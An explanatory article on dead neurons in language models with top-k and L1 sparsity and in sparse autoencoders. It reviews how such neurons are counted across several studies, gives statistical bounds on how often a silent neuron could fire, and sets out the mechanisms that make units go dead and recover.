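# Dead neurons under top-k sparsity: unused capacity or hidden off-distribution behaviour

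## What is a dead neuron when only k neurons may fire?

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a running state, a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part consists of many units called neurons. In some models, a top-k rule keeps the outputs of the k most active neurons in the layer on each token and sets all the others to zero.

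When researchers run a top-k model over test data, they may find that some neurons in a layer never fire. They usually call these dead neurons. Such neurons may be capacity the model did not need, or they may respond to something the test data lacks, in which case the weights encode behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

### Keys and values

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described such a layer as a memory with one entry per neuron. Each entry has a key and a value, both vectors of the same length as the running state x. The product of x with the key is the neuron's pre-activation, a number that grows as x points more nearly in the key's direction. A function called ReLU leaves this number alone if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise.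 The layer's output, leaving aside a constant term, is

y = Σ ReLU(x · keyᵢ) valueᵢ

and the model adds y to the running state. A neuron with a pre-activation of 3 adds three times its value. A neuron with a pre-activation of −3 adds nothing.

Experiments as well as algebra support the names "key" and "value". Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students who read the passages found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as phrases that end in a range of times. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token matched the token that followed its key's top passage in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

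The memory picture does not fit every neuron. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found some that respond to a token's position and hardly at all to what the text is about. Dead neurons pose a more basic problem, because this way of finding out what a neuron does starts from passages that make it fire, and a dead neuron has none.

### What the top-k rule adds

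Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories with feed-forward layers of this form:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The rows of the matrix V_in are the keys, and the columns of V_out are the values. The layer computes every pre-activation, sets the negative ones to zero, then keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It multiplies each remaining activation by that neuron's value and adds up the results. In the main model each layer has 8,192 neurons and k is 8, so about one neuron in a thousand fires on a token. Korznikov and colleagues speak of exactly k active neurons, but k is a maximum, since ReLU may leave fewer than k neurons above zero.

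Some researchers used the top-k rule to get neurons that people can interpret, reasoning that each neuron must specialise when so few can fire per token. Others use it to save computation. *Spark Transformer* (2025) describes a model in which an approximate top-k rule keeps close to 8 per cent of feed-forward neurons active until the end of training.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) also applies the top-k rule to several existing language models after training. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, keeping only ten neurons active per token lowered the share of neurons that fired at least once from 99.9 to 98.4 per cent. Ordinary training had already shaped the neurons that fell silent. A neuron that goes silent early in the training of a top-k model may have had much less chance to learn anything, so the two cases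 should be treated separately even when the counts of silent neurons are similar.

An L1 penalty makes layers sparse more indirectly, by adding a term to the training loss proportional to the average size of the activations. Training then gives up a little predictive accuracy for smaller activations, and many of them settle at zero, but nothing caps the number of neurons that fire. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, measured the effect in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 neurons fired on a token. A mild penalty brought the average below 30, but the peak count within a layer was often more than ten times that layer's mean. Even under the heaviest penalty, where less than one neuron fired on average, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred.

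In an L1 model, an unusual input can activate many extra neurons at once. A top-k rule limits the number of active neurons to k, so if k are already active, a neuron that fires on an unusual input displaces one that would otherwise have contributed. A neuron under this rule can also have a positive pre-activation on every token and still never contribute, because it never ranks among the top k. This can't happen in the L1 model.

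### A layer of four neurons

Four neurons, two-dimensional inputs and k = 1 are enough to show both routes. The keys are A = (4, 0), B = (0, 4), C = (−2, −1) and D = (1, 1), and the test data consist of three inputs. The pre-activation of A on the input (2, 1) is 4 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 8, and the other entries follow the same way.

| Input | A | B | C | D | Neuron that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | 4 | −5 | 3 | A |
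| (1, 2) | 4 | 8 | −4 | 3 | B |
| (3, 2) | 12 | 8 | −8 | 5 | A |

C and D are both dead on these data. ReLU sets C to zero every time because C's key vector points away from every test input. D is positive after ReLU on every input but always ranks third, so it would not fire here even with k = 2.

They behave differently on other inputs. On (−1, −1), the four pre-activations are −4, −4, 3 and −2, so C fires. On (−3, 1), they are −12, 4, 5 and −2, so C fires again, this time displacing B, which would otherwise have fired at 4.

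No such input exists for D. Its key is a quarter of A's key plus a quarter of B's, so its pre-activation is half the average of theirs. Whenever D's pre-activation is positive, the larger of A's and B's is at least twice as big, so D can never come first. But D can fire when k = 2. For example, the input (3, 0) gives pre-activations of 12 for A, 3 for D, 0 for B and −6 for C, so A and D fire.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, studied the same geometry in the final layer of language models, where the candidates are words in the vocabulary rather than neurons. In their example, one of four weight vectors in a plane lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and no input gives it the highest score. Likewise, D lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and the origin. The origin is included because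 a neuron's score has to exceed zero as well as the scores of competing neurons. A real layer has thousands of keys in hundreds of dimensions and usually a larger k, so whether it contains any neuron like D has to be calculated.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the evidence on dead units comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers train an SAE on the recorded activations of a trained model to express each activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions. An encoder computes z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), a decoder rebuilds the vector as W_dec z + b, and training reduces the squared error between the two vectors. Each entry of z is called a latent. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose the top-k rule over an L1 penalty because the penalty only approximates a limit on the number of active latents and also shrinks the ones that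 stay active. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that SAE latents die in both of the ways described above, which they named dead-by-ReLU (neuron C) and dead-by-TopK (neuron D). As Ye and colleagues point out, an SAE's arithmetic is nearly that of a feed-forward layer, but removing the SAE doesn't change the model's output. A dead latent is therefore a defect in a tool for studying the model, whereas a dead neuron is part of the model itself. Most learned units also don't correspond to single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Across Gemma models of increasing size, between 3.6 and 17.7 per cent of transcoder units matched a single neuron in both input and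 output weights. These units produced over half the activity in late layers, while the rest varied more from one training run to the next. Results on how competition silences units may well carry over from SAEs to neurons, but results on what a silent unit contains need to be checked in the model itself.

### Dead on which data?

A neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens in a stated dataset on which its output is not zero. A dead neuron is one whose firing rate on that dataset is zero, or below a stated threshold. The term has no definite meaning unless both the dataset and the threshold are given. Korznikov and colleagues set the threshold at one firing per million tokens of validation data, while Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as dead only if it never fired on a dataset of more than 20 million tokens. A neuron that fires once every two million tokens would be dead under Korznikov's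 threshold, even though it should fire about ten times in a dataset the size of Voita's.

The dataset's contents matter as much as its size. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, in every domain they tried. An evaluation that skipped the opening tokens would count all of them as dead. Similarly, the validation data in *Sparse Transformer* consists of children's stories, so its count of dead neurons doesn't show whether those neurons would fire on legal contracts or computer code.

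Voita and colleagues noted that the silent neurons they counted might be incapable of firing, or might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. They did not settle which, and they did not consider a third possibility, that a neuron can fire on an unfamiliar input without having learned anything about it. A firing rate of zero is compatible with all three.

A neuron is **unreachable** if no possible input makes it fire. D is unreachable at k = 1 but not at k = 2, so unreachability depends on the selection rule and the neurons it competes with, as well as on the neuron itself. It also depends on the earlier layers. Some vector might switch a neuron on in principle, but the neuron is still unreachable if no text makes the earlier layers produce such a vector. Deleting an unreachable neuron doesn't change the output on any text, so the neuron is unused capacity in the model as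 it stands, and no new test data can overturn that conclusion. This doesn't settle whether a different training run could have put the neuron to use.

A dead neuron may be able to fire only incidentally. Suppose C's key and value are still the random numbers they held before training. On (−1, −1), C fires because the input happens to align with its key, and the layer adds three times a random vector to the running state. The disturbance is worse on (−3, 1), because B's contribution is also lost. The output may change a good deal, but the change reflects nothing the model learned about such inputs. "Unused capacity" fairly describes what training stored in the neuron, but it is a poor guide to whether the neuron can be deleted safely, because deletion would alter the output on unfamiliar text, perhaps for the better.

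C could instead carry **hidden behaviour**. Suppose its key is the same, but the training data included a handful of inputs like (−1, −1), and training fitted the key to detect them and the value to favour a particular continuation. C still never fires on the test data and still fires on (−1, −1) with a strength of 3, but it now carries a learned function. "Hidden" means only that this function is unobserved on the data at hand, not that anything concealed it. Firing alone does not establish this case. The weights must encode something learned about the input, and the firing must change the model's final output, which it may not do if later layers cancel the contribution. If both conditions hold, the neuron is not unused capacity, and pruning it because of its firing rate removes something the model had learned to do.

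## How many neurons never fire, and how far can the counts be trusted?

### The Sparse Transformer grid

Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer so that interpretability researchers could test their methods on a language model whose units are already known. To choose its width and k, they trained 35 models and counted the dead neurons in each. Every model has five layers, eight attention heads and a running state of 256 numbers. Each layer has 256 × M neurons, where the width multiplier M is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, so layers range from 256 to 16,384 neurons. The cap k is 8, 16, 32 or 64, and a fifth version at each width has no cap.

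Korznikov and colleagues trained all the models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Training ran for 300,000 steps, each covering 64 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of about 4.9 billion tokens. They then counted the dead neurons on validation stories, using a threshold of one firing per million tokens, a convention from work on sparse autoencoders. This threshold is far below the rate of an ordinary neuron. In a layer of 16,384 neurons with k = 8, a neuron with an equal share of the activity would fire on up to 488 tokens per million.

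Dead neurons are most common where the layer is wide and k is small. At M = 64 and k = 8, 22.9 per cent of neurons were dead, or roughly 3,750 in a single layer. Raising k to 16 at the same width lowered the share to 15.7 per cent (roughly 2,570 neurons), and halving the width at k = 8 lowered it to 3.5 per cent (roughly 290). Doubling the layer from 8,192 to 16,384 neurons at k = 8 therefore added only about 4,700 live ones.

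Korznikov and colleagues describe dead neurons as a negligible problem at smaller widths, but they give the limit as M = 32 in the text and M = 16 in a figure caption. The caption's limit is safer to use, because 3.5 per cent of neurons are dead in the M = 32 model. They chose that model as their main one because it was the sparsest with a proportion of dead neurons they found acceptable.

Two models can let the same share of neurons fire on each token and still differ in how many die. The cap is one neuron in 1,024 both at M = 64 with k = 16 and at M = 32 with k = 8, but 15.7 per cent of neurons were dead in the wider model and 3.5 per cent in the narrower one. Width also seems to affect how many neurons die.

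This matters to anyone designing such a model, because width is also what pays for a small k. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the validation loss (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of all 35 models with the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015)

The formula requires a value of k even for the seven uncapped models, and Korznikov and colleagues do not state which value they used. They estimate that cutting k from 64 to 8 without raising the loss requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide. A designer who wants very sparse activity therefore has a reason to widen the layer, but the number of dead neurons also increases with width.

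The 22.9 per cent figure is approximate. All 35 models share one random seed and one order of training data, so the grid doesn't show how much the share would vary between repeated runs. Every 1,000 steps, the training procedure also gave random new weights to neurons that fired fewer than five times per million tokens, and the 22.9 per cent remained dead despite these resets. A neuron that fires three times per million tokens would count as live in the final tally, although training would have reset it at that rate. Korznikov and colleagues released all the models, with checkpoints from every tenth of training, so other researchers can recount at a different threshold.

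### Other sparse language models

Cetin and colleagues found a larger share of inactive neurons in models made sparse by an L1 penalty. At the penalty they recommend, more than 30 per cent of neurons were inactive on average across the layers of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, or about 1,700 of the 5,632 neurons in a typical layer. Heavier penalties left more neurons inactive. Each neuron in these models multiplies two numbers computed from its input. One of them, the gate, passes through ReLU, so the neuron contributes nothing when its gate is zero.

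Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as "permanently inactive" if it did not fire during a single training step, which covers just over a million tokens. The share of inactive neurons exceeded 30 per cent after about 1,000 steps and then levelled off, but this does not prove that the same neurons were silent each time. A neuron that fires at random on one token in a million would be silent in about 35 per cent of steps, so it would move in and out of the inactive group. Some of the 30 per cent may be neurons of this kind.

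A third way to make a model sparse is to set most of its weights to zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this with models trained on Python code, the sparsest of which keep about one weight in 1,000. They also applied a mild variant of the top-k rule, keeping the quarter of activations that are largest in magnitude. They report that their training procedure leads to "many dead neurons". To limit the problem, they made every neuron keep at least four non-zero weights, and they suspect that this keeps some irrelevant neurons alive artificially. A count of dead neurons in these models would therefore depend partly on this minimum.

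### Models with no sparsity rule

Fewer neurons also fire as training proceeds in ordinary ReLU transformers, which have neither a cap nor a penalty on activity. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) tracked T5-Base, an encoder-decoder language model. About half of its neurons fired on a given token at the start of training, and an average of 2.7 per cent did at the end.

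A low share of neurons active per token is not evidence of dead neurons. The 8 per cent in *Spark Transformer* is also a per-token share, and it would be the same whether every neuron fired on 8 per cent of tokens or 8 per cent of neurons fired on every token and the rest never fired.

Li and colleagues measured how often each of the 3,072 neurons in the first encoder layer of a trained T5-Base fired across 800 examples of 512 tokens each, or 409,600 tokens. Every neuron fired at least once. The least active fired on about 0.001 per cent of tokens, or roughly four times, and 99 per cent of the neurons fired on more than 1 per cent of tokens. The other layers looked similar. Activity in this model is therefore sparse because different neurons fire on different tokens, not because many neurons never fire.

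By contrast, Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens. OPT is a family of publicly available ReLU language models, the smallest of which has 125 million parameters. The text included Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems, computer code, legal documents and biomedical abstracts, so narrow test data does not explain the result. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often.

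The early layers also stand out in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024), for which Wild and Anderson trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer on web text. They measured activity over single tokens, sequences of 512 tokens and batches of 16 sequences (8,192 tokens). The last column below is 100 minus the batch figure.

| Layer | Fire on an average token (%) | Fire within a sequence (%) | Fire within a batch (%) | Silent for the whole batch (%) |
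|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 71.0 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 86.1 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 58.0 | 95.6 | 4.4 |

Layer 5 has the lowest activity per token, yet most of its neurons fire at least once in the batch. Layer 1 is more active on an average token, but the same small group of neurons fires again and again.

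The table also shows that the share of silent neurons depends on how much text is tested. In layer 5, 49.3 per cent of neurons are silent over an average sequence, but only 13.9 per cent are silent over 16 sequences. More text would probably lower the share further. In layer 1, the same increase in text lowers the share only from 87.8 to 86.7 per cent. Most of the silent neurons there either cannot fire on this kind of text or fire very rarely.

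Neurons that are silent during training can also start firing later. In the last layer, 12.5 per cent of neurons did not fire in the first training batch, but nearly all of them were firing by the end. In layer 1, 97 per cent of neurons fired in the first batch, and most of those later stopped. Wild and Anderson therefore hesitate to call a neuron dead very early in training. Later in training, they regard silence over one batch as strong evidence that the model can do without the neuron, because forcing such neurons to stay at zero for the rest of training made no measurable difference to accuracy.

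Wild and Anderson's results give some idea of how much the dead share can vary between runs of one design. In layer 1, 86.7 per cent of neurons were silent with a peak learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) of 0.003, and 62.6 per cent with a rate of 0.001. Another run, which they describe as using a standard setting, left 77.3 per cent silent. Differences of ten percentage points may arise without any deliberate change to the model, which is a reason for caution about shares from a single run, including those in the Sparse Transformer grid.

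### Comparing the shares

Comparing these results requires an estimate of how much text was examined for the Sparse Transformer. Korznikov and colleagues published profiles of 20 neurons from their main model, and some profiles give both the number of firings and the firing rate. One neuron fired 11,405 times at a rate of 0.45 per cent, which implies about 2.5 million tokens, and other profiles imply similar totals. If the profiles and the count of dead neurons used the same validation data, a neuron was counted as dead if it fired no more than twice.

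| Study | Model | Sparsity rule | Tokens examined | Threshold for "dead" | Dead share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | M = 64, k = 8 | Top-k | About 2.5 million (estimate) | Under 1 firing per million | 22.9% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | M = 64, k = 16 | Top-k | About 2.5 million (estimate) | Under 1 firing per million | 15.7% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | M = 32, k = 8 | Top-k | About 2.5 million (estimate) | Under 1 firing per million | 3.5% |
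| Cetin and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | L1 penalty | About 1 million | No firings | Over 30% |
| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 66 billion parameters | None beyond ReLU | Over 20 million | No firings | Over 70% in some early layers |
| Wild and Anderson | Six layers | None beyond ReLU | 8,192 | No firings | 4.4% to 86.7%, by layer |
| Li and colleagues | T5-Base, first encoder layer | None beyond ReLU | 409,600 | No firings | 0% |

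The last column doesn't rank the models reliably, because the longest test used more than 2,400 times as much text as the shortest. Across all six layers, about 30 per cent of the neurons in Wild and Anderson's model were silent, close to the figure for the L1 model. But the L1 neurons stayed silent for about 128 times as many tokens, so the similar percentages don't represent the same degree of inactivity.

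A short test can make an active neuron appear dead. One neuron in the last layer of the Sparse Transformer responds to the phrase "made sure", usually near the end of a story in which a character has learned a lesson. It fired 182 times in roughly 2.5 million tokens, a rate about 73 times Korznikov and colleagues' threshold for a dead neuron. In a test of 8,192 tokens, it would fire 0.6 times on average. If its firings were scattered at random, it would have a 55 per cent chance of not firing at all and so appearing dead.

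Some comparisons are still valid. If a neuron counts as dead only when it never fires, adding text cannot raise the number of dead neurons, because a neuron that has fired once no longer qualifies. The OPT layers with over 70 per cent dead neurons would have shown at least as many on any smaller part of the same text, so their high share cannot be the result of a short test.

The length of the test also cannot explain why T5-Base had no dead neurons in its first encoder layer while Wild and Anderson's model had so many in its first layer. A neuron that fires on 1 per cent of tokens would fire about 82 times in 8,192 tokens. Since 99 per cent of the T5 neurons fire more often than that, at most 1 per cent of them would have appeared dead in the shorter test. The cause must lie in the models or the text. Wild and Anderson's layers are more than ten times as wide, which fits the pattern in the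 Sparse Transformer grid, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to be good evidence about width.

The studies also define firing differently. A neuron that has positive pre-activations but never ranks in the top k counts as dead in the Sparse Transformer but would count as live in OPT.

Many recent language models replace ReLU with a smooth function such as SiLU, which gives small negative outputs where ReLU gives zero. Cetin and colleagues trained a version of their model with SiLU and recorded all 5,632 neurons in a layer as non-zero. A test for neurons whose output is always zero would find none in such a model, however little some neurons contribute.

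### What silence can rule out

A neuron that does not fire during a test might still fire on rarer inputs of the same kind. The length of the test sets a limit on how often. Suppose a neuron fires on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it stays silent for n tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with silence, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p. Taking natural logarithms gives

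n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the neuron would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of never firing in the sample, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. The bound does not show that the neuron ever fires, because the true rate could be zero.

For a neuron that was silent over 20 million tokens of the OPT test, the bound is 1.5 firings per 10 million tokens. Language models train on so much text that a neuron firing at this rate could still fire many times during training, for example 15,000 times over a run of 100 billion tokens.

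Shorter tests rule out much less. For one of Cetin and colleagues' training steps, the bound is about 2.9 firings per million tokens, which is three firings per step, or 90,000 over the 30,000 steps of training. For Wild and Anderson's batch, the bound is one firing in about 2,700 tokens. A neuron in the widest Sparse Transformer with k = 8 would fire about once in 2,048 tokens if it took an equal share of the activity, a rate barely above that bound.

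The Sparse Transformer needs a slightly different calculation because its threshold for a dead neuron is one firing per million tokens, not zero. A neuron firing at exactly that rate would fire about 4,900 times in 4.9 billion tokens of training. The measured rate is also uncertain. If the validation data came to 2.5 million tokens, a neuron that fired twice would count as dead. The 95 per cent upper bound for a count of two is 6.3 expected firings, compared with 3 for a count of zero, so the true rate could be about 2.5 per million, or some 12,000 firings over the training run. A neuron that counts as dead in this model could therefore respond to something that came up thousands of times in the training stories.

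These products describe how often the finished neuron would fire over the whole training set, not how often it fired during training, when its weights and those of the layers before it were still changing. Most of the silent neurons in Wild and Anderson's first layer had fired in the first batch, so their past activity could be far higher than the bound suggests. In the Sparse Transformer, a reset may also have replaced the weights that produced a neuron's earlier firings.

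The bound also applies to only one neuron at a time. Among neurons whose true rate is exactly 3/n, one in 20 will be silent by chance, so in a large layer some silent neurons may have true rates above the bound. A bound that covers all N neurons in a layer at once replaces 3 with ln(N/0.05). For the 5,632 neurons in a layer of Cetin and colleagues' model, this is 11.6, so the bound rises from 2.9 to about 11 firings per million tokens.

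### Why neighbouring tokens weaken the bound

The rule of three treats each token as an independent trial, but tokens in real text are not independent. A neuron that responds to chess will fire many times in the few documents that discuss chess and never in the rest, so a test with a million tokens from 500 documents offers only 500 independent chances to find it.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a test contains m documents of L tokens each, so that n = mL, and a neuron fires c times in every document on its subject and never in any other. If the neuron is silent throughout, the rule of three applies to documents, and up to 3/m of all documents could be on its subject. Each of those would contain c firings in L tokens. The highest firing rate per token that remains compatible with silence is therefore

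(3/m) × (c/L) = 3c/n

The bound is c times weaker than the simple version. Wild and Anderson's measurements suggest a plausible size for c. Among the layer 5 neurons that fired at all in a 512-token sequence, the most active tenth fired on at least 3.7 per cent of tokens, or about 19 times. This is only a rough guide to c, because some of these neurons may fire at a steady rate in all text. With c = 20, the bound for OPT rises from 0.15 to 3 firings per million tokens, or up to 3,000 per billion training tokens.

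Position in the text can have the same effect, as with the OPT neurons that fire only at the first few tokens. Each of Cetin and colleagues' training steps contains over a million tokens but only 512 sequences, and therefore 512 opening tokens. A neuron that responds to certain openings could fail to fire during a step even if it fires on up to 0.6 per cent of opening tokens overall.

The largest clusters are whole categories of text. Voita and colleagues name nine sources for their 20 million tokens. Adding more text from those sources would tighten the bound for similar text, but a neuron that responds only to another kind of text could still never fire on it, and the rule of three sets no limit on how often that neuron would fire on the kind it responds to.

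## Why does a top-k rule leave neurons silent?

Training changes a neuron's own weights only through the tokens on which it fires, so a silent neuron tends to stay silent. Neurons first fall silent for more than one reason. In sparse autoencoders, the average activation can determine before the first training step whether a latent will be dead. In the ReLU transformer that Wild and Anderson followed, most of the neurons that ended up dead fired at the start and stopped later.

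### The zero-gradient trap

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Let aᵢ be neuron i's output after ReLU and the top-k rule, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The neuron adds aᵢ times its value to that output, so on each token

gradient for valueᵢ = aᵢ g

gradient for keyᵢ = (g · valueᵢ) x if the neuron fires, and 0 if it does not

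On a token where a neuron is silent, the gradients for its key and value are both zero. A slight change to the key would leave the neuron silent, and a change to the value would be multiplied by zero, so neither would affect the loss. This holds whether the neuron ranked ninth when k = 8 or had a pre-activation far below zero.

AdamW, which Korznikov and colleagues used for the Sparse Transformer, can still change a silent neuron's weights, because it normally shrinks weights slightly at every step regardless of the gradient. Shrinking a key can't turn a negative pre-activation positive, and it makes a positive one less likely to reach the top k.

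A silent neuron can therefore revive only if something else in the network changes. In the four-neuron layer described above, C can fire only if earlier layers produce different inputs. D, which was positive but outranked, could also revive if training shortened the keys of A and B. If those keys were a quarter as long, D would be selected on all three test inputs.

### How the average input silences units

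Simon and colleagues investigated why so many SAE latents get stuck this way. They found that most latents in the badly affected SAEs were dead before training began. They had expected to find that unusual activations distort the gradients and slowly break training.

An SAE starts with random encoder weights and a bias of zero. A latent's pre-activation on an activation vector x is then w · x, where w is the latent's encoder weights, the counterpart of a neuron's key. If μ is the average of x over the data,

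w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term, the shift, is the same for every input, while the second, the signal, varies. In the four-neuron layer, the three test inputs average (2, 1.67), which gives C a shift of −5.67. Its signals on the three inputs are 0.67, 1.67 and −2.33, so even the largest leaves C at −4, well below zero.

Large shifts arise when some dimensions of the activation vector have a large value that is nearly constant across tokens. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets a shift of 10 and fires on every token, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero respond to the content of the input.

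Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the average vector and ‖σ‖ is the length of the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. The share of latents that are dead before training follows from γ in three steps.

If w is a random unit vector in d dimensions, its dot product with any fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. Shifts therefore vary across latents with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. By the same reasoning, a latent's signal varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.

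Second, find how negative a shift must be for no input to overcome it. Among N independent inputs, the expected number with a signal more than C standard deviations above zero is N(1 − Φ(C)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Simon and colleagues put the cut-off where this number equals 1, so

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

For the 100,000 inputs in their tests, C is 4.26. A latent counts as dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d.

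Third, divide this cut-off by the standard deviation of the shifts. The √d cancels and leaves −C/γ, so the share of latents that never rise above zero is

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

A top-k rule sets a higher bar. When γ is large, the shifts of different latents lie so far apart that the signals can seldom change their order, and nearly the same k latents win on every input. The bar is then the shift that only k of the n latents exceed. It lies t_k standard deviations above the average shift of zero, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). A latent whose shift falls short of the bar by less than C standard deviations of the signal can still win at least once, so

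P(dead by top-k) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the usual setting in these experiments, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 3, C/γ is 1.42. The first formula gives Φ(−1.42), or about 8 per cent, and the second gives Φ(1.00), or about 84 per cent.

| γ | C/γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.42 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 34% | 98% |
| 30 | 0.14 | 44% | 99% |
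| Limit as γ grows | 0 | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column also counts the latents in the column before it, since a latent that never rises above zero can't reach the top 64. At γ = 3, competition therefore accounts for 76 of the 84 percentage points. Extending the test to a million inputs raises C to 4.75, but the share of latents that never reach the top 64 at γ = 3 falls only from 84 to 80 per cent.

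### How well the formulas fit real models

Simon and colleagues measured γ and the death rate of untrained SAEs for 454 combinations of model and layer, using 19 models that process text, images, proteins or DNA. Spearman's rank correlation between γ and the death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by top-k, although the formulas contain nothing fitted to these data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put all the combinations in the same order.

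They also trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, an early language model, where γ is below 1. On AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, γ is about 15 and 72 per cent of latents were dead. SAEs on language models can also start with many dead latents. In the layers that Simon and colleagues list, top-k left 3.6 per cent of latents dead before training for Pythia-70M, 32.7 per cent for GPT-2 and 67.5 per cent for ModernBERT.

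The ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents when extreme signals are more common than in a normal distribution. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, not the 4.3 used in the formula. Some latents that the formula counts as dead in such a layer are silent on nearly all inputs but fire on a few extreme ones.

### Fast and slow recovery

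Training can revive many of these initially silent latents. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with a chosen γ. At γ = 20, latents that were positive but outside the top k revived within about 200,000 steps. The latents that fire on every input first develop large activations, because together they have to reproduce the average vector. Once they reproduce it, their activations shrink, which lowers the score needed to enter the top k and lets other latents in.

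Latents below zero recover much more slowly because only the bias can raise them. The SAE subtracts its bias from x before encoding, so the shift disappears as the bias approaches μ. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, the outranked latents revived as before, but those below zero stayed dead for the whole run.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, the effect of changing an encoder weight is proportional to the size of the input, while the effect of changing the bias is not, so the weights adapt to a large average first. Second, once the live latents reproduce the average, little error remains to push the bias towards it. At γ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99 per cent of μ within roughly 200,000 steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50 to 70 per cent of the distance to μ after two million steps, and 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead.

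Recovery time also depends on the absolute size of μ. A layer of AlphaFold3 and a layer of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15, and the SAEs trained on them both started with about 98 per cent of latents dead. The average vector was about 160 times as long in the AlphaFold3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98 per cent of latents were still dead in the AlphaFold3 SAE, compared with 83 per cent in the ESM3 SAE.

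During the fast recovery, some live latents fall below zero and die as the dominant latents shrink. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. At γ = 20, these deaths cancelled about half of the fast recovery. At γ of 30 or more, they cancelled nearly all of it, so the total number of dead latents hardly changed, although many individual latents had died or revived.

AuxK mainly prevents these collateral deaths. This additional loss uses dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave, but it applies ReLU first, so latents below zero get no gradient. Latents that are positive but outranked do get one, which keeps many of them from falling below zero. AuxK didn't make the bias learn noticeably faster. It therefore helps most at moderate γ, where collateral death causes much of the damage, and least at high γ, where most of the latents below zero started there.

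### Removing the average

If the average input makes latents go dead, subtracting it should prevent this. Simon and colleagues subtracted it by mean-centring, which starts the bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. Before any training, this lowered the share of dead latents from 83 per cent to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3. In a longer training run on ESM3, the share stayed near zero with mean-centring, but ended at about 25 per cent with AuxK and about 75 per cent without any remedy.

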